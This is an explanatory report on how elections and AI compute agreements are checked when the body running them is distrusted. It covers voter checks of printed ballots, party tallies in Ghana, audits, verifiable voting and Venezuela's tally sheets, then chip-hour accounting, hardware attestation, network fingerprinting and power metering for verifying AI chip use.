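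Some systems rely on voters to do the checking themselves, rather than to believe a message that somebody else has checked. With a ballot-marking device, the voter makes choices on a touch screen, the machine prints a paper ballot, and the voter can read it before feeding it into a scanner. If a corrupt machine prints the wrong name, a later audit of the paper won't reveal the fraud, because only the voter knows which name should be there.

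Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, set up mock polling places in two Michigan libraries with machines they had programmed to alter one contest on every printed ballot. They told 241 visitors that they were testing the usability of new equipment. Without prompting, 40% of people looked at the printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

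Roughly five in six of those who looked therefore didn't report the error. Most had probably missed it, since only 7.8% of all participants identified it in an exit survey. Participants knew that their votes wouldn't count, which may have made them less careful than real voters. But Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes research in a real polling place, where about half of voters didn't inspect their printed ballots.

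Many voters may not realise there is anything to check. The Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* reports that fewer than half of participants understood that officials would count the paper as their vote. Many thought the machine, or "the cloud", had already recorded their vote.

People detect errors much more often with help. In the Michigan study, detection rose to 14% on average when poll workers reminded people to review the printout. It reached 73% when people got the reminder and also voted from a written list of candidates the researchers had given them. Kortum, Byrne and colleagues required participants to examine their altered ballots, and concluded in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* that voters can detect errors. The weakness is in how carefully people check their ballots when nobody requires them to.

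### When a few checkers are enough

A check can work even if most people never use it. Suppose that a forger alters 100 result forms on their way to a national total, and that opposition agents hold their own copies of only 5% of all forms. If the forger picks forms without knowing which ones the agents have, the chance that at least one forgery meets an honest copy is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

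That agent can show the copy to a newspaper or a judge, and everyone else benefits without checking anything.

The reasoning fails if the forger can predict who will check. Parties often have few agents in their opponents' strongholds, so if a forger alters forms only there, there may be no copies to compare them with. It also fails if nobody has to act on a discrepancy, as in Nigeria's Rivers state, where outsiders found one but the official total stood.

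Ballot-marking devices have another difficulty, which is that a voter who complains has no proof. A poll worker can't tell whether the machine changed the vote or the voter pressed the wrong name, so it takes many complaints to make anyone suspicious. Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many there would be. Imagine a contest with a margin of 1% and 1,000 voters at each polling place. The winner leads by ten votes per polling place, and a cheat can erase that lead by moving five votes. If voters catch and correct a share *c* of the altered ballots, the cheat must alter 5 ÷ (1 − *c*) of them for five to survive. The number of complaints at each polling place is then

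5*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

If voters correct 80% of the altered ballots, each polling place gets 20 complaints, and officials would probably investigate. If they correct 20%, each place gets 1.25. At the 6.6% rate from the libraries, each gets 0.35, or about one complaint for every three polling places.

In a contest with a million voters, even that low rate would produce about 350 complaints. If machines that work correctly normally draw far fewer, an official who collected the complaints centrally might see a pattern that no single poll worker could. Rare complaints could then be useful even if voters were no more careful than they are now.

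These calculations don't depend on public opinion. A forger who fears exposure may give up even if most voters have never heard of the check, so a safeguard can reduce cheating without changing confidence. Measuring its effect on cheating requires a different kind of study, such as a field experiment in Afghanistan that tested whether photographing result sheets reduced fraud. Confidence can also rise without cheating becoming any harder, as happened in Brazil when people read about safeguards.

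### Estonia's vote-checking app

Estonians have been able to vote online since 2005 and to check their votes with a phone since 2013. In the 2019 parliamentary election, 43.8% of voters cast their ballots online, according to *Vote Secrecy and Voter Feedback*.

valimised.ee's *Checking of an i-vote*, the official guide, explains the procedure. After the vote, the computer displays a square barcode, which the voter scans with an app on a phone. The app then shows whether the vote has reached the central server and records the right choice. Because the phone is a separate device, malicious software on the computer alone should not be able to hide a changed vote.

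The check covers the vote's transmission to the server but not the count. It also relies on voters trusting the app's maker, Cybernetica, which helped to develop the voting system. A voter who suspects the company of helping to rig elections would want an app from somebody else.

The app makes large-scale tampering risky even if few voters use it. If one in 20 online voters checked their votes, and malicious software altered 1,000 votes at random, about 50 people would see a choice they hadn't made. Like the voters in Michigan, they couldn't prove what they had chosen, but 50 similar complaints would be hard to dismiss as mistakes.

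It is harder to tell whether the app has made Estonians more trusting. Solvak (2019) reports in *Online Elections* that, on average, nearly 70% of people trusted internet voting between 2005 and 2019. That average covers eight years without the app and six with it, so it can't isolate the app's effect. Solvak also found that people who trust internet voting are more likely to use it, so a survey of online voters alone would overstate the system's popularity.

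*I Know, Therefore, I Trust?* (Romanov, Duenas Cid and Solvak, 2025) examines whether voters rely more on trust in institutions as digital voting becomes more complex. In surveys after Estonian elections, trust in institutions predicted trust in internet voting better than trust in technology did, which suggests that many voters do. These are correlations, and a well-run voting system could also improve people's opinion of the state. But if trust in the state mostly came first, voters could trust the same app much less in a country like Nigeria, where only 16% of citizens trusted the electoral commission in 2024.

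### Labels from outsiders

A certification label requires less effort from the public than a checking app does, because someone else has already done the check. A company that sells an AI product might display one to show that an outside body has tested it. The company NewsGuard provides similar labels for news, employing people to rate the reliability of news sites and showing the ratings beside articles. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* describes an experiment in which these labels did little, on average, to improve the quality of the news people read and did not reduce their false beliefs.

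Labels on news sources are only loosely comparable to labels on AI products. Most readers already have favourite news sources, and a label may not change an old habit. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar AI products has less to go on and might pay more attention to a label. But few customers could tell whether an AI product deserved its label, whereas news readers can at least judge an article for themselves.

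The American audit experiment suggests that the certifier named on the label would matter, and that different customers might react to the same name in opposite ways. To test this for AI, researchers could ask people how much they trust a developer, then show them the same product with no label, a label from a body the developer pays, or a label from a known critic. They should include some products that failed the certifier's tests and show people the failing result. If trust rose for those products too, people would be responding to the presence of a label rather than to the certifier's findings.

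## What has worked when the body running an election is distrusted?

Only 28% of Ghanaians trusted their Electoral Commission "somewhat" or "a lot" in August 2024, down from 59% in 2012 (Selormey 2024, *Views on trust in institutions, corruption and elections*). Ghana held a presidential election on 7 December 2024, and the losing candidate, Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia, conceded the next morning, before the commission's national centre had announced any results. He could do so without the commission's figures because his party had its own copies of the result forms.

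### How Ghana's parties counted for themselves

In Ghana, the presiding officer records the results on a carbonised form called a pink sheet, which produces a copy for every candidate's agent. The agents sign it, the officer reads out the figures, and a copy goes on the wall of the polling station, according to MyJoyOnline. The two main parties, Bawumia's New Patriotic Party (NPP) and the opposition National Democratic Congress (NDC), had agents at 99% of polling stations, according to BusinessGhana's *2024 General Elections in Ghana and Related Issues*.

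The commission collected results slowly. Officials carried the paper forms to constituency centres, combined the results by region, and faxed each region's results to the capital. The Fourth Estate's *Delays, distrust and deaths inside Ghana's election collation crisis* (2025) estimates that the parties, whose agents sent in figures straight from the polling stations, finished at least 43 hours earlier.

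An NPP official said the party knew by about 11.30 p.m. on election night that it had lost, according to GhanaWeb's *The Battle of Collation Systems* (2024). Bawumia cited "our own internal collation" in his concession speech, quoted in JURIST's *Ghana dispatch* (2024). Some advisers had wanted to wait because they weren't sure the data were right. In a later speech to supporters, reported in Nsemgh's *Bawumia* (2024), Bawumia said that the figures came from the party's own system and that a delay could lead to violence because people would think the government was rigging the count.

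### Why Bawumia conceded

The copies explain how Bawumia knew the result so early and why he believed it, but they don't explain as well why he accepted it.

The commission declared the NDC's John Mahama the winner by a very large margin, with 6,328,397 votes (56.55%) to Bawumia's 4,657,304 (41.61%). Results from nine of the 276 constituencies were missing, and allAfrica put their votes at about 947,116. Even if Bawumia had won all of those votes, Mahama would still have led by more than 700,000.

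The 2020 election was much closer. The NPP's candidate beat Mahama by 517,405 votes, or about four percentage points. Both parties again had agents at over 99% of polling stations, and the agents again received copies of the forms, according to an election observers' statement reprinted in the Evening Mail. Mahama nevertheless challenged the result in the Supreme Court, which dismissed the case. It did not help the commission that it had to correct errors in its own declaration, as the business newspaper B&FT reported.

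Bawumia also had less reason than Mahama to suspect the commission. *Ghanaians want fair and competitive elections, but mistrust the electoral commission* (Asante-Darko, 2024) reports that half of the ruling party's supporters trusted the commission in 2022, compared with 23% of opposition supporters. Bawumia's own government had appointed the commission's chair, so few people would have believed that the commission had rigged the election against that government. The opposition, whose supporters distrusted the commission more, won and so never had to accept a defeat.

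Ghana's habit of alternating power between parties probably mattered too. No party has held the presidency for more than two consecutive terms since 1992, and Chin (2024) notes in *Why Ghana's Election Matters Across Africa* that 82% of Ghanaians thought the country was heading in the wrong direction. The NPP could therefore expect to lose the election but return to power later.

In Nigeria, by contrast, neither of the main challengers in 2023 produced a national tally from their agents' forms. Peter Mac Manu, the campaign manager for Ghana's NPP, was unimpressed by their complaints about the failed portal and asked, "Where are your documents from the polling stations?", according to allAfrica.

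### What the copies could not do

The parties' tallies reassured their leaders more than their supporters. CDD-Ghana (2024), a research institute in Accra, counted 76 violent incidents and six deaths linked to the election. Crowds burned the commission's office in Damongo and destroyed result forms at several collation centres.

A copy that convinces a party may also have no official force. In the Ablekuma North parliamentary seat, officials could not declare a winner after irregularities that included the loss of original pink sheets. The commission eventually held a re-run, which brought more violence (JURIST's later *Ghana dispatch*). According to a partisan article on GhanaWeb (2025), the commission accepted only originals, so candidates could not use scanned copies. Scans are easy to forge, so the commission has reason to be careful with them, but it could accept a party's carbon copy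 when a rival party's copy matches it.

Collecting the copies is also expensive. The NDC says it trained 153,000 people and gave them an exam. Callers posing as researchers then asked recruits how they would vote, to screen out infiltrators. Smaller parties can't do this, and CDD-Ghana's *The 2024 Presidential & Parliamentary Elections* (2024) argues that the burden of protecting the vote falls too heavily on parties.

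### Estimating the result from a sample

Parallel vote tabulation needs far fewer people because observers go only to a random sample of polling stations. They watch the voting and the count and report each station's official figures. Observers first used the method in the Philippines in 1986, and Yiaga Africa used it in Nigeria in 2023.

The sample must be random because the stations that report first are rarely typical. The NPP was ahead in its own tally after about 2,500 stations and behind after about 8,000. The NDC dealt with this by comparing each station's result with its result in 2020. With a random sample, the order of reporting doesn't matter once all the reports are in.

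The Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO), a network of Ghanaian civil society groups, sent observers to 1,500 of the country's roughly 40,000 stations in 2024. It estimated Mahama's share at 56.9%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points, according to Ansah (2024), in *CODEO confirms presidential results, affirms accuracy*. For a simple random sample of *n* stations of similar size, the margin of error is about

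1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a candidate's share varies between stations. If Mahama's share typically differed from the average by 24 points, which is plausible in a country with strong party regions, the margin is

1.96 × 24 ÷ √1,500 ≈ 1.2 points

CODEO could therefore be about 95% confident that the true share was between 55.7% and 58.1%. That range includes the official 56.55%, and all of it is above 50%, the share a candidate needs to avoid a run-off.

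The 1,500 stations held around 400,000 votes. A random sample of 400,000 individual voters would have a margin of error below 0.2 points, but neighbours tend to vote alike, so each extra vote from the same station adds little information.

CODEO's sample also exposed a mistake in the official turnout. The commission announced 60.9%, but CODEO estimated 64.1%, give or take 0.6 points, for the same 267 constituencies. The figures in Graphic Online's *EC declares Mahama as President-elect* show that the commission had divided the votes from 267 constituencies by the registered voters in all 276. The 947,116 "votes" missing from the other nine constituencies seem to have been registered voters, because subtracting them from the national register gives a turnout of 64.1%, the same as CODEO's estimate. The commission later published a turnout of 63.97% for 275 constituencies, according to Modern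 Ghana's *2024 polls*.

A sample can't settle a very close race. Kenya's winner in 2022 had 50.49% of the vote, and an estimate with a margin of error of 1.2 points could not have shown whether he had passed 50%. Observers also record the count that officials announce, so stuffed ballots enter the estimate unless somebody sees the stuffing. The list of sampled stations must stay secret until voting ends, since officials who knew it could cheat only at other stations.

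People must trust the observers too. Foreign governments helped to fund CODEO's work in 2020, which might make some voters suspicious. In 2024 CODEO had all its data by midnight on election day but, following its usual practice, released its estimate only after the commission's declaration. A sceptic could suspect that it had adjusted the estimate to match. CODEO could answer that suspicion, and still wait for the commission to declare first, by publishing a commitment (a fingerprint of its estimate) at midnight and revealing the estimate after the declaration.

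### A letter to Afghan polling officials

Outside records may also discourage cheating. Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, tested this during Afghanistan's parliamentary election of 18 September 2010. Officials posted each result form outside the polling centre and sent a copy to be added up, which took about a month. The election commission then published the results for each polling station online. Anyone who had photographed a posted form could compare it with the published figures.

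The researchers chose 471 polling centres in 19 provincial capitals, all in areas safe enough for their staff. On election day they delivered a letter to the managers of 238 randomly chosen centres, saying that someone would photograph the forms the next day and look for changes. Managers at the other 233 centres got no letter, but staff tried to photograph the forms at all 471.

Fraud was common. The researchers obtained usable photographs from 346 polling stations, and at 78% of them the later figures differed from the posted ones. In one case, a form that had recorded votes for several candidates later recorded none.

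The letters reduced the share of centres where election materials were stolen or damaged from 18.9% to 8.1%. They also cut votes for the best-connected candidate in each province by about a quarter, from roughly 21 per station to 15. The letters are the likely cause because they were assigned at random.

The evidence from the photographs is weaker. Among candidates with ties to the official who ran the provincial count, the average change in votes was 17.2 without a letter and 5.5 with one. But centres that received a letter were also more likely to leave their forms on the wall, so the two groups of photographs are not directly comparable. After adjusting for this, Callen and Long estimated a reduction between 9.4 and 17.2 votes. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 32 votes to an increase of eight, so on this measure alone the letters may have had no effect.

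Candidates may have cheated in other ways instead, and The American Prospect quotes a report in Slate that some did. They don't seem to have moved their cheating to nearby polling centres, since a letter to one centre was associated with a further reduction of about seven votes at another centre within a kilometre.

The letters worked without changing the commission or requiring anyone to believe it. But the commission did have to publish results for each polling station, because the photographs could not have been compared with a national total alone.

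### When a machine counts the votes

Party agents can watch people count paper ballots but can't see how software counts votes. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed in 2006 to test whether a voting system is software-independent, meaning that a hidden fault in its software can't change the outcome without leaving detectable evidence. A scanner that counts hand-marked ballots passes because people can recount the paper. The German machines that stored votes only in memory fail. A stricter version of the test also requires that officials be able to correct the outcome without rerunning the election.

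Software independence makes errors detectable, but somebody still has to look for them. In *Evidence-Based Elections* (2012), Philip Stark and David Wagner argued that officials should have to produce convincing evidence that the declared winner won. They proposed keeping a paper record that voters can check, auditing how officials stored and handled it, and only then using it to test the machine count. The storage and handling audit comes first because a recount of paper that someone has replaced would confirm the wrong winner.

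The last step is a risk-limiting audit. Its risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will approve a wrong outcome. Suppose that a scanner counts a million ballots and reports that Amber beat Blue by 5% of them. Misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so the outcome can be wrong only if the scanner misread at least 2.5% of the ballots. Auditors draw *n* ballots at random and compare each with the scanner's record of it. If the outcome is wrong, the chance that all *n* match is at most

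(1 − *m* ÷ 2)ⁿ

where *m* is the margin. With *m* = 0.05, this falls below 5% at *n* = 119. A margin of 1% would require 598 ballots. The total number of ballots barely matters, which is why a small sample can test a national count. If auditors find mismatches, they draw more ballots and, if necessary, count them all by hand.

Many scanners don't keep a record that auditors can match to a particular sheet of paper. Without one, auditors can only read the sampled ballots and check whether they favour Amber strongly enough. For the same 5% margin and risk limit, that takes about 2,400 ballots on average.

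The operator could still defeat an audit it controls. If officials knew which ballots the auditors would draw, they could correct the scanner's records for only those ballots. They should commit to all the records first, then let rival parties roll dice in public to choose the sample. The parties also need to have watched the boxes since the polls closed. Even then, a recount cannot detect the 80 stuffed papers at Mill Street, because they are real ballot papers in the right box.

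### Following an encrypted vote

End-to-end verifiable voting is designed so that, without relying on anyone to guard a ballot box, voters can confirm that officials counted their votes. In a typical design, the voting machine encrypts each vote, turning it into a string that nobody can read without a secret key. The voter takes home a receipt with a short code computed from that string. After the election, officials publish every encrypted vote, and the voter can check that the code matches one of them.

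Anyone can also check the total. Some forms of encryption allow a calculation on the encrypted votes to produce the encrypted sum:

Enc(*a*) × Enc(*b*) = Enc(*a* + *b*)

Several trustees, ideally from rival parties, each hold part of the decryption key. Together they decrypt only the total, so individual votes stay secret, and they publish a mathematical proof that the decryption is correct.

The machine might still encrypt a vote for Blue when the voter chose Amber. To guard against this, the machine must print the fingerprint before the voter chooses whether to cast the ballot or challenge it. If the voter challenges it, the machine reveals the random number it used, and anyone can use another computer to check which vote it encrypted. The voter then discards that ballot and votes again. If enough voters challenge their ballots, the machine risks exposure each time it cheats.

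Voters still have to take some things on trust. Officials could add encrypted votes for people who stayed at home, so somebody must compare the number of votes with the number of people who signed in. If all the trustees collude, they can read individual votes. Few people can follow the proofs, so most would have to rely on experts. Germany's constitutional court refused to accept that reliance for the country's voting machines.

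Voters also face the dispute problem. Like the Michigan voters with altered printouts, they may know of an error but be unable to prove it. If a challenge reveals a vote for Blue, a voter who says they pressed Amber could be right, mistaken or lying to discredit the election. A record of what the voter pressed would settle the dispute, but the voter could then show it to someone buying votes or making threats.

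Designers have solved parts of this problem. If the machine digitally signs each receipt, a voter whose fingerprint is missing from the public list has evidence that anyone can check. Scantegrity II, which Takoma Park, Maryland, used in 2009, also gave voters evidence for disputing how a choice was recorded. Marking an oval with a special pen revealed a short code printed in invisible ink. If the website showed a different code, the voter could report the one on the ballot, which would be hard to guess without marking that oval. The codes looked random, so they didn't reveal the vote to anyone else.

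In *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (2020), Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Philip Stark named two properties that a voting system needs. A system is contestable if someone who finds an error that changed the outcome can prove it to the public. It is defensible if officials can prove that a correct outcome is correct. An honest but distrusted commission needs a defensible system because otherwise it has no way to refute false complaints from its opponents.

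### Venezuela: proof without power

Venezuela's voting machines gave the opposition unusually good evidence. When voting closed on 28 July 2024, each machine printed a tally sheet with its totals and a QR code. Polling staff and party witnesses signed the sheet, and the witnesses were entitled to copies. The opposition had organised volunteers across the country to collect these copies, but officials at some polling places refused to hand them over.

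That night the National Electoral Council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won 51.2% of the vote to 44.2% for Edmundo González, the main opposition candidate. It did not publish results by polling place and blamed a cyberattack for its problems. The opposition posted its tally sheets online, eventually covering 25,073 of 30,026 voting machines (83.5%). These showed about 7.3 million votes for González and 3.3 million for Maduro.

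The missing sheets could hardly have changed the winner. Venezuela had about 21.4 million registered voters, an average of 713 per machine. If every voter at the 4,953 missing machines had turned out and chosen Maduro, he would have gained about 3.5 million votes and still lost.

The council's first figures were also suspicious. It gave Maduro 5,150,092 of 10,058,774 votes, which is the nearest whole number to 51.2% of the total. González's 4,445,978 votes were the nearest whole number to 44.2%. In genuine counts, both candidates' votes would be that close to a percentage with one decimal place in about one in 100 million elections. Someone may have innocently calculated the votes from rounded percentages, but in that case the council did not publish the actual count.

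The opposition had a motive to forge the sheets, so independent checks mattered. The Associated Press processed images from 79% of the machines and found 6.89 million votes for González, nearly half a million more than Maduro's official total. A panel of United Nations experts, invited by the council, examined a sample of the sheets and found that they had all the security features of the originals. The Carter Center, an American organisation that the council had also invited to observe, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic.

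Government officials called the sheets forgeries. But Maduro's party also had witnesses at the polling places, and they were entitled to copies of the same sheets. The party could easily have exposed a forgery by publishing its paper copies, which a cyberattack on the council could not have altered. The government's failure to publish them is therefore strong evidence against it. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal upheld Maduro's victory in August 2024 after a private review, and it did not publish the detailed results either.

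The tally sheets persuaded many outsiders. The United States recognised González as the winner, and Brazil and Colombia, whose left-wing presidents had been on good terms with Maduro, pressed him to release the full results. In Venezuela, security forces arrested about 2,000 people after protests. A judge issued a warrant for González's arrest, and he left for Spain in September. Maduro began a new term in January 2025. When American forces seized him a year later, the presidency passed to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, not to González.

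## Where does compute verification still depend on the operator?

Compute verification can cover what AI chips are doing, how much work they have done and where they are. The operator may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a regulator, a rival government or an international body. An AI developer may do most of its work in a few buildings that it controls, so a verifier who wants an independent copy of the records first has to get a person or a device inside. In an election, by contrast, rival parties can make their own copies of the records produced at thousands of polling places.

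### Why governments might want to check

Governments are reluctant to restrict their own AI developers if they can't tell whether rivals are doing the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development. He replied that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

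Chips are convenient to check because the largest AI systems need so many of them. In 2023 the United States began to require reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rule it later withdrew. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI training. At that speed, one A100 would need about 10,000 years to reach the threshold, so a developer would need about 10,000 of them to reach it in a year. Newer chips are faster, but a developer would still need thousands of them.

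Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered tracking resources other than compute, but electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no physical space. They therefore focused on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, which also keeps inspectors away from small companies and home computers.

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips by country, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If verification let officials check how a buyer used the chips, they might allow more sales. But Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

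### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues start from self-reporting, in which operators declare which large groups of chips they own and how they used the chips, including the models, data and code. The verifier then has to check four claims, and each check resembles a problem in verifying an election.

| Claim about AI chips | Similar claim in an election |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran as described | Each result form matches the count |
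| The declared work obeyed the rules | Officials ran the vote lawfully |
| The known data centres did no other large-scale work | No known polling place's form is missing |
| There are no unknown data centres | The official list includes every polling place |

A scheme is only about as good as its weakest check, because an operator who cheats will violate the claim that is hardest to verify. If the verifier would catch 95% of violations of the first three claims but only 20% of violations of the fourth, a well-informed cheat has about a 20% chance of being caught. Even perfect checks would show only that the operator followed the rule, not whether limiting operations makes AI safer.

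Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices: taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Ideally each layer would check all four claims by itself, so that the others would still work if one failed. In 2025 they thought operators could probably get around the technical layers until engineers made substantial progress on them.

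### Counting chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so a data centre with 10,000 AI chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its register lists 6.6 million as used for answering customers' questions and 0.4 million for small experiments, leaving 0.2 million unexplained. If a forbidden training run would need at least 2 million, the verifier can conclude that none took place that month.

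*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. The verifier needs to keep a running total, since ten months of unexplained hours at this rate would also add up to 2 million. The total needs to include other sites too, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several data centres.

The sum is as easy to repeat as a national election total, but both are only as reliable as the figures added up. The operator writes the register, so the result is meaningless unless the 6.6 million hours actually went to customers and the site has 10,000 chips.

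Inspectors can verify the number of chips without new technology, by counting them on site and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately if operators let the inspectors in. The cameras would belong to the verifier but stay in the operator's building, so the verifier would have to trust that nobody had tampered with them between visits.

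Scher and Thiergart recommend finding unknown data centres by tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Verifiers would then rely less on the operator, but they would also have to rely on the manufacturers' production records and on everyone who handles the chips before they reach a data centre.

### Repeating a sample of the work

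The verifier can test an entry in the register by repeating part of the work. During a training run, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data, and gives the verifier a commitment (a fingerprint) for each file so that the operator can't swap the files later. The verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, runs the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier copy, and compares the result with the later one.

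A match is good evidence that the declared code and data produced the later copy. It doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier still needs to account for the remaining chip-hours.

The match will often be inexact even if the operator is honest. Computers round numbers, so adding the same long list in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips don't always add in the same order. The verifier has to accept small differences without accepting a false record. Baker and colleagues list better tests for false records among the problems researchers still need to solve.

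Agreeing on where to repeat the work is also difficult. A verifier using the operator's computers would have to trust the operator about the result, while a verifier using its own would need the operator to hand its most valuable secrets to a possible rival. An opposition party can photograph an election result form because the form is public, but no developer will let a competitor have a copy of its model.

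Scher and Thiergart conclude that the method needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest a small group of computers that both sides can physically secure. These computers could take in large amounts of data but release only a brief verdict, such as "pass" or "fail". Each side would still have to trust the building, the hardware and its own ability to notice interference.

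### Evidence from the chip itself

The verifier could request a record of the work, signed by the chip, instead of repeating the work. This form of attestation relies on two features that some AI chips already have. *Secure boot* is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software, which could then log what the chip does. *Confidential computing* lets several parties supply encrypted data to a program they have all examined. The chip runs the program without revealing the data to anyone, then signs the result.

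Nvidia, Google and China's Huawei are among the companies that have built or announced versions of confidential computing. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used existing versions to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot shows that confidential computing works between parties willing to cooperate. It is much weaker evidence that the technology would work against an operator that was a government determined to cheat, and Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

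The chipmaker builds these features and usually decides which software is approved, while the operator holds the chips, so the verifier has to trust both. Baker and colleagues say it may be possible to let the verifier approve the software instead, but the verifier would still rely on the chipmaker to build the chip properly.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose flexHEG, hardware built for this purpose. They argue that it would be extremely hard to find an inspector that all the major powers trust, so they want a device to do the job.

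Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, through which all data and instructions would pass. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would erase the signing key, and buyers could choose a version that also destroyed the AI chip.

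Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the device's whole design and having the factories monitored "to the satisfaction of all relevant parties", so that rivals will accept it. Publication lets experts from any country look for flaws, but the verifier must still believe that the device in the data centre matches the published design. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a 2026 survey of ways to check how companies design and make chips found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

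The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking very large training jobs that don't have a licence. It might need new software about every three months and block the AI chip if the update didn't arrive. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner or a group of governments voting together could have the power to change the rules. An operator that installed such a device would be accepting inspection and also giving whoever controls the updates the power to stop its chips from working.

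### Fingerprinting the network traffic

A June 2026 proposal by Cankaya and colleagues does not require both sides to trust the same processor. A "Secure Gateway Device" would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would hash everything that entered or left and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the full data. The verifier could later pick some hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would check whether the declared work explains the data.

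The hashes would give the verifier an outside record, which nobody had for the Kenyan commission's server logs in 2017. Once a rival holds the hashes, the operator can't edit its traffic records without the rival finding out.

The operator also needs to know that the device sends the verifier only hashes, not secrets. The design therefore includes an optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre between two outputs. One output goes to the verifier and the other to the operator, who can recompute every hash and confirm that the device sends nothing else. The operator can't use its output to interfere with the verifier's.

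Network messages also contain some fields that a sender can fill in freely, and the gateway would overwrite these with random numbers. Neither side would accept numbers chosen by the other, so they would generate them with a coin-flip protocol. In a simple version, the operator picks a secret number *a* and sends a commitment to it. The verifier replies with a number *b*, the operator reveals *a*, and a formula combines the two. The operator can't change *a* after seeing *b*, and the verifier has to choose *b* without knowing *a*, so neither can control the outcome.

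The proposal assumes that somebody is physically monitoring the building, so that all traffic passes through the gateway. It relies on other methods to find unknown data centres and decide whether declared work is lawful. It aims to stop the results of undeclared computing from leaving the building over the network, but would not directly prevent the computing itself. It also depends on future rules to limit the data that nobody can check by repeating the work, such as temperature readings from the chips.

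The scheme also leaves repeating the work, and the facility where that would happen, as a separate problem. So it removes the need for a jointly trusted processor at the gateway, but it still requires a place where both sides are willing to examine secret data.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for sites with at least 100,000 AI chips and focused on data centres that answer customers' requests. They had not built a demonstration device, but estimated that one would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A government or charity could afford to build one to test whether the idea works.

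### Metering the power

The simplest device could be a power meter that the verifier supplies and attaches to the cable feeding the chips. Its readings would never pass through the operator's software. Every operation uses energy, which suggests that the total should indicate how much computing took place.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this idea in an analysis they first published in October 2026. In simplified form, the energy *E* that the meter records is

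*E* = *r* × *C* + *E*₀

where *C* is the number of operations, *r* is the average energy per operation, and *E*₀ covers everything else, such as cooling and idle chips. The verifier wants to know *C* but measures only *E*. In the number format that the researchers assumed the operator had declared, *r* ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule. After allowing for *E*₀, a reading of 2.19 joules could therefore mean one trillion operations or two trillion.

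The analysis assumes a trusted meter, whose readings nobody can forge, and a trusted declaration, meaning that the work the operator declared really ran. Both assumptions favour the verifier. The meter can't confirm the second, because it records how much energy the chips used but not which work they used it for. Under these assumptions, the remaining question is how much extra work the operator could have run without raising total energy use above what the declared work might explain.

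Kimpson and colleagues express the amount of undeclared work that could go undetected as a fraction, β, of the declared type of work that the machine could do at full speed in the same period. β can exceed 1 because chips perform some types of arithmetic faster than others. They calculated that β is at most 1.16 for the chip they tested. In their experiments, undeclared work with a β of 0.41 went undetected, so the true limit lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Over a 30-day month, 0.41 is equivalent to about 12 days of full-speed computing on that chip, which makes a meter alone a weak check.

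If the verifier also repeats the declared work on its own hardware and measures the energy used, the upper limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34. This requires knowing how fast the chip's internal clock was running, and nobody yet has a deployable way to find out. Without that information, the limit stays at about 1. With further assumptions about the kind of undeclared work and the chip's idle power, it falls to 0.059, or less than two days in the month. The researchers present this as a case study, not a general guarantee.

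Some features of the experiment make the method look better than it would be in practice. The energy readings came from counters inside the A100 chips, and a suspicious verifier would not accept them. A separate meter would also pick up cooling and power supply losses, making the result less precise. Nobody has yet worked out the limit for a whole data centre.

### Evidence from people

The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering, none of which needs special hardware. A secret project that uses thousands of chips for months also needs staff, and some of them might report it, contradict one another in interviews or come to the attention of an intelligence agency. All three layers can provide evidence that the operator didn't choose, as party agents can at a polling place.

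Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and intelligence gathering could offer some assurance with little preparation. How much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in an authoritarian country may have good reason to stay silent, so protecting whistleblowers matters as much as giving them a phone line to call. An intelligence agency that publishes its evidence may expose its sources, so a government may believe its own spies but be unable to convince anyone else.

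### What exists and what is still on paper

No government has a complete system for checking how a rival uses AI chips. Some of the parts needed are already on sale, while others are still only proposals.

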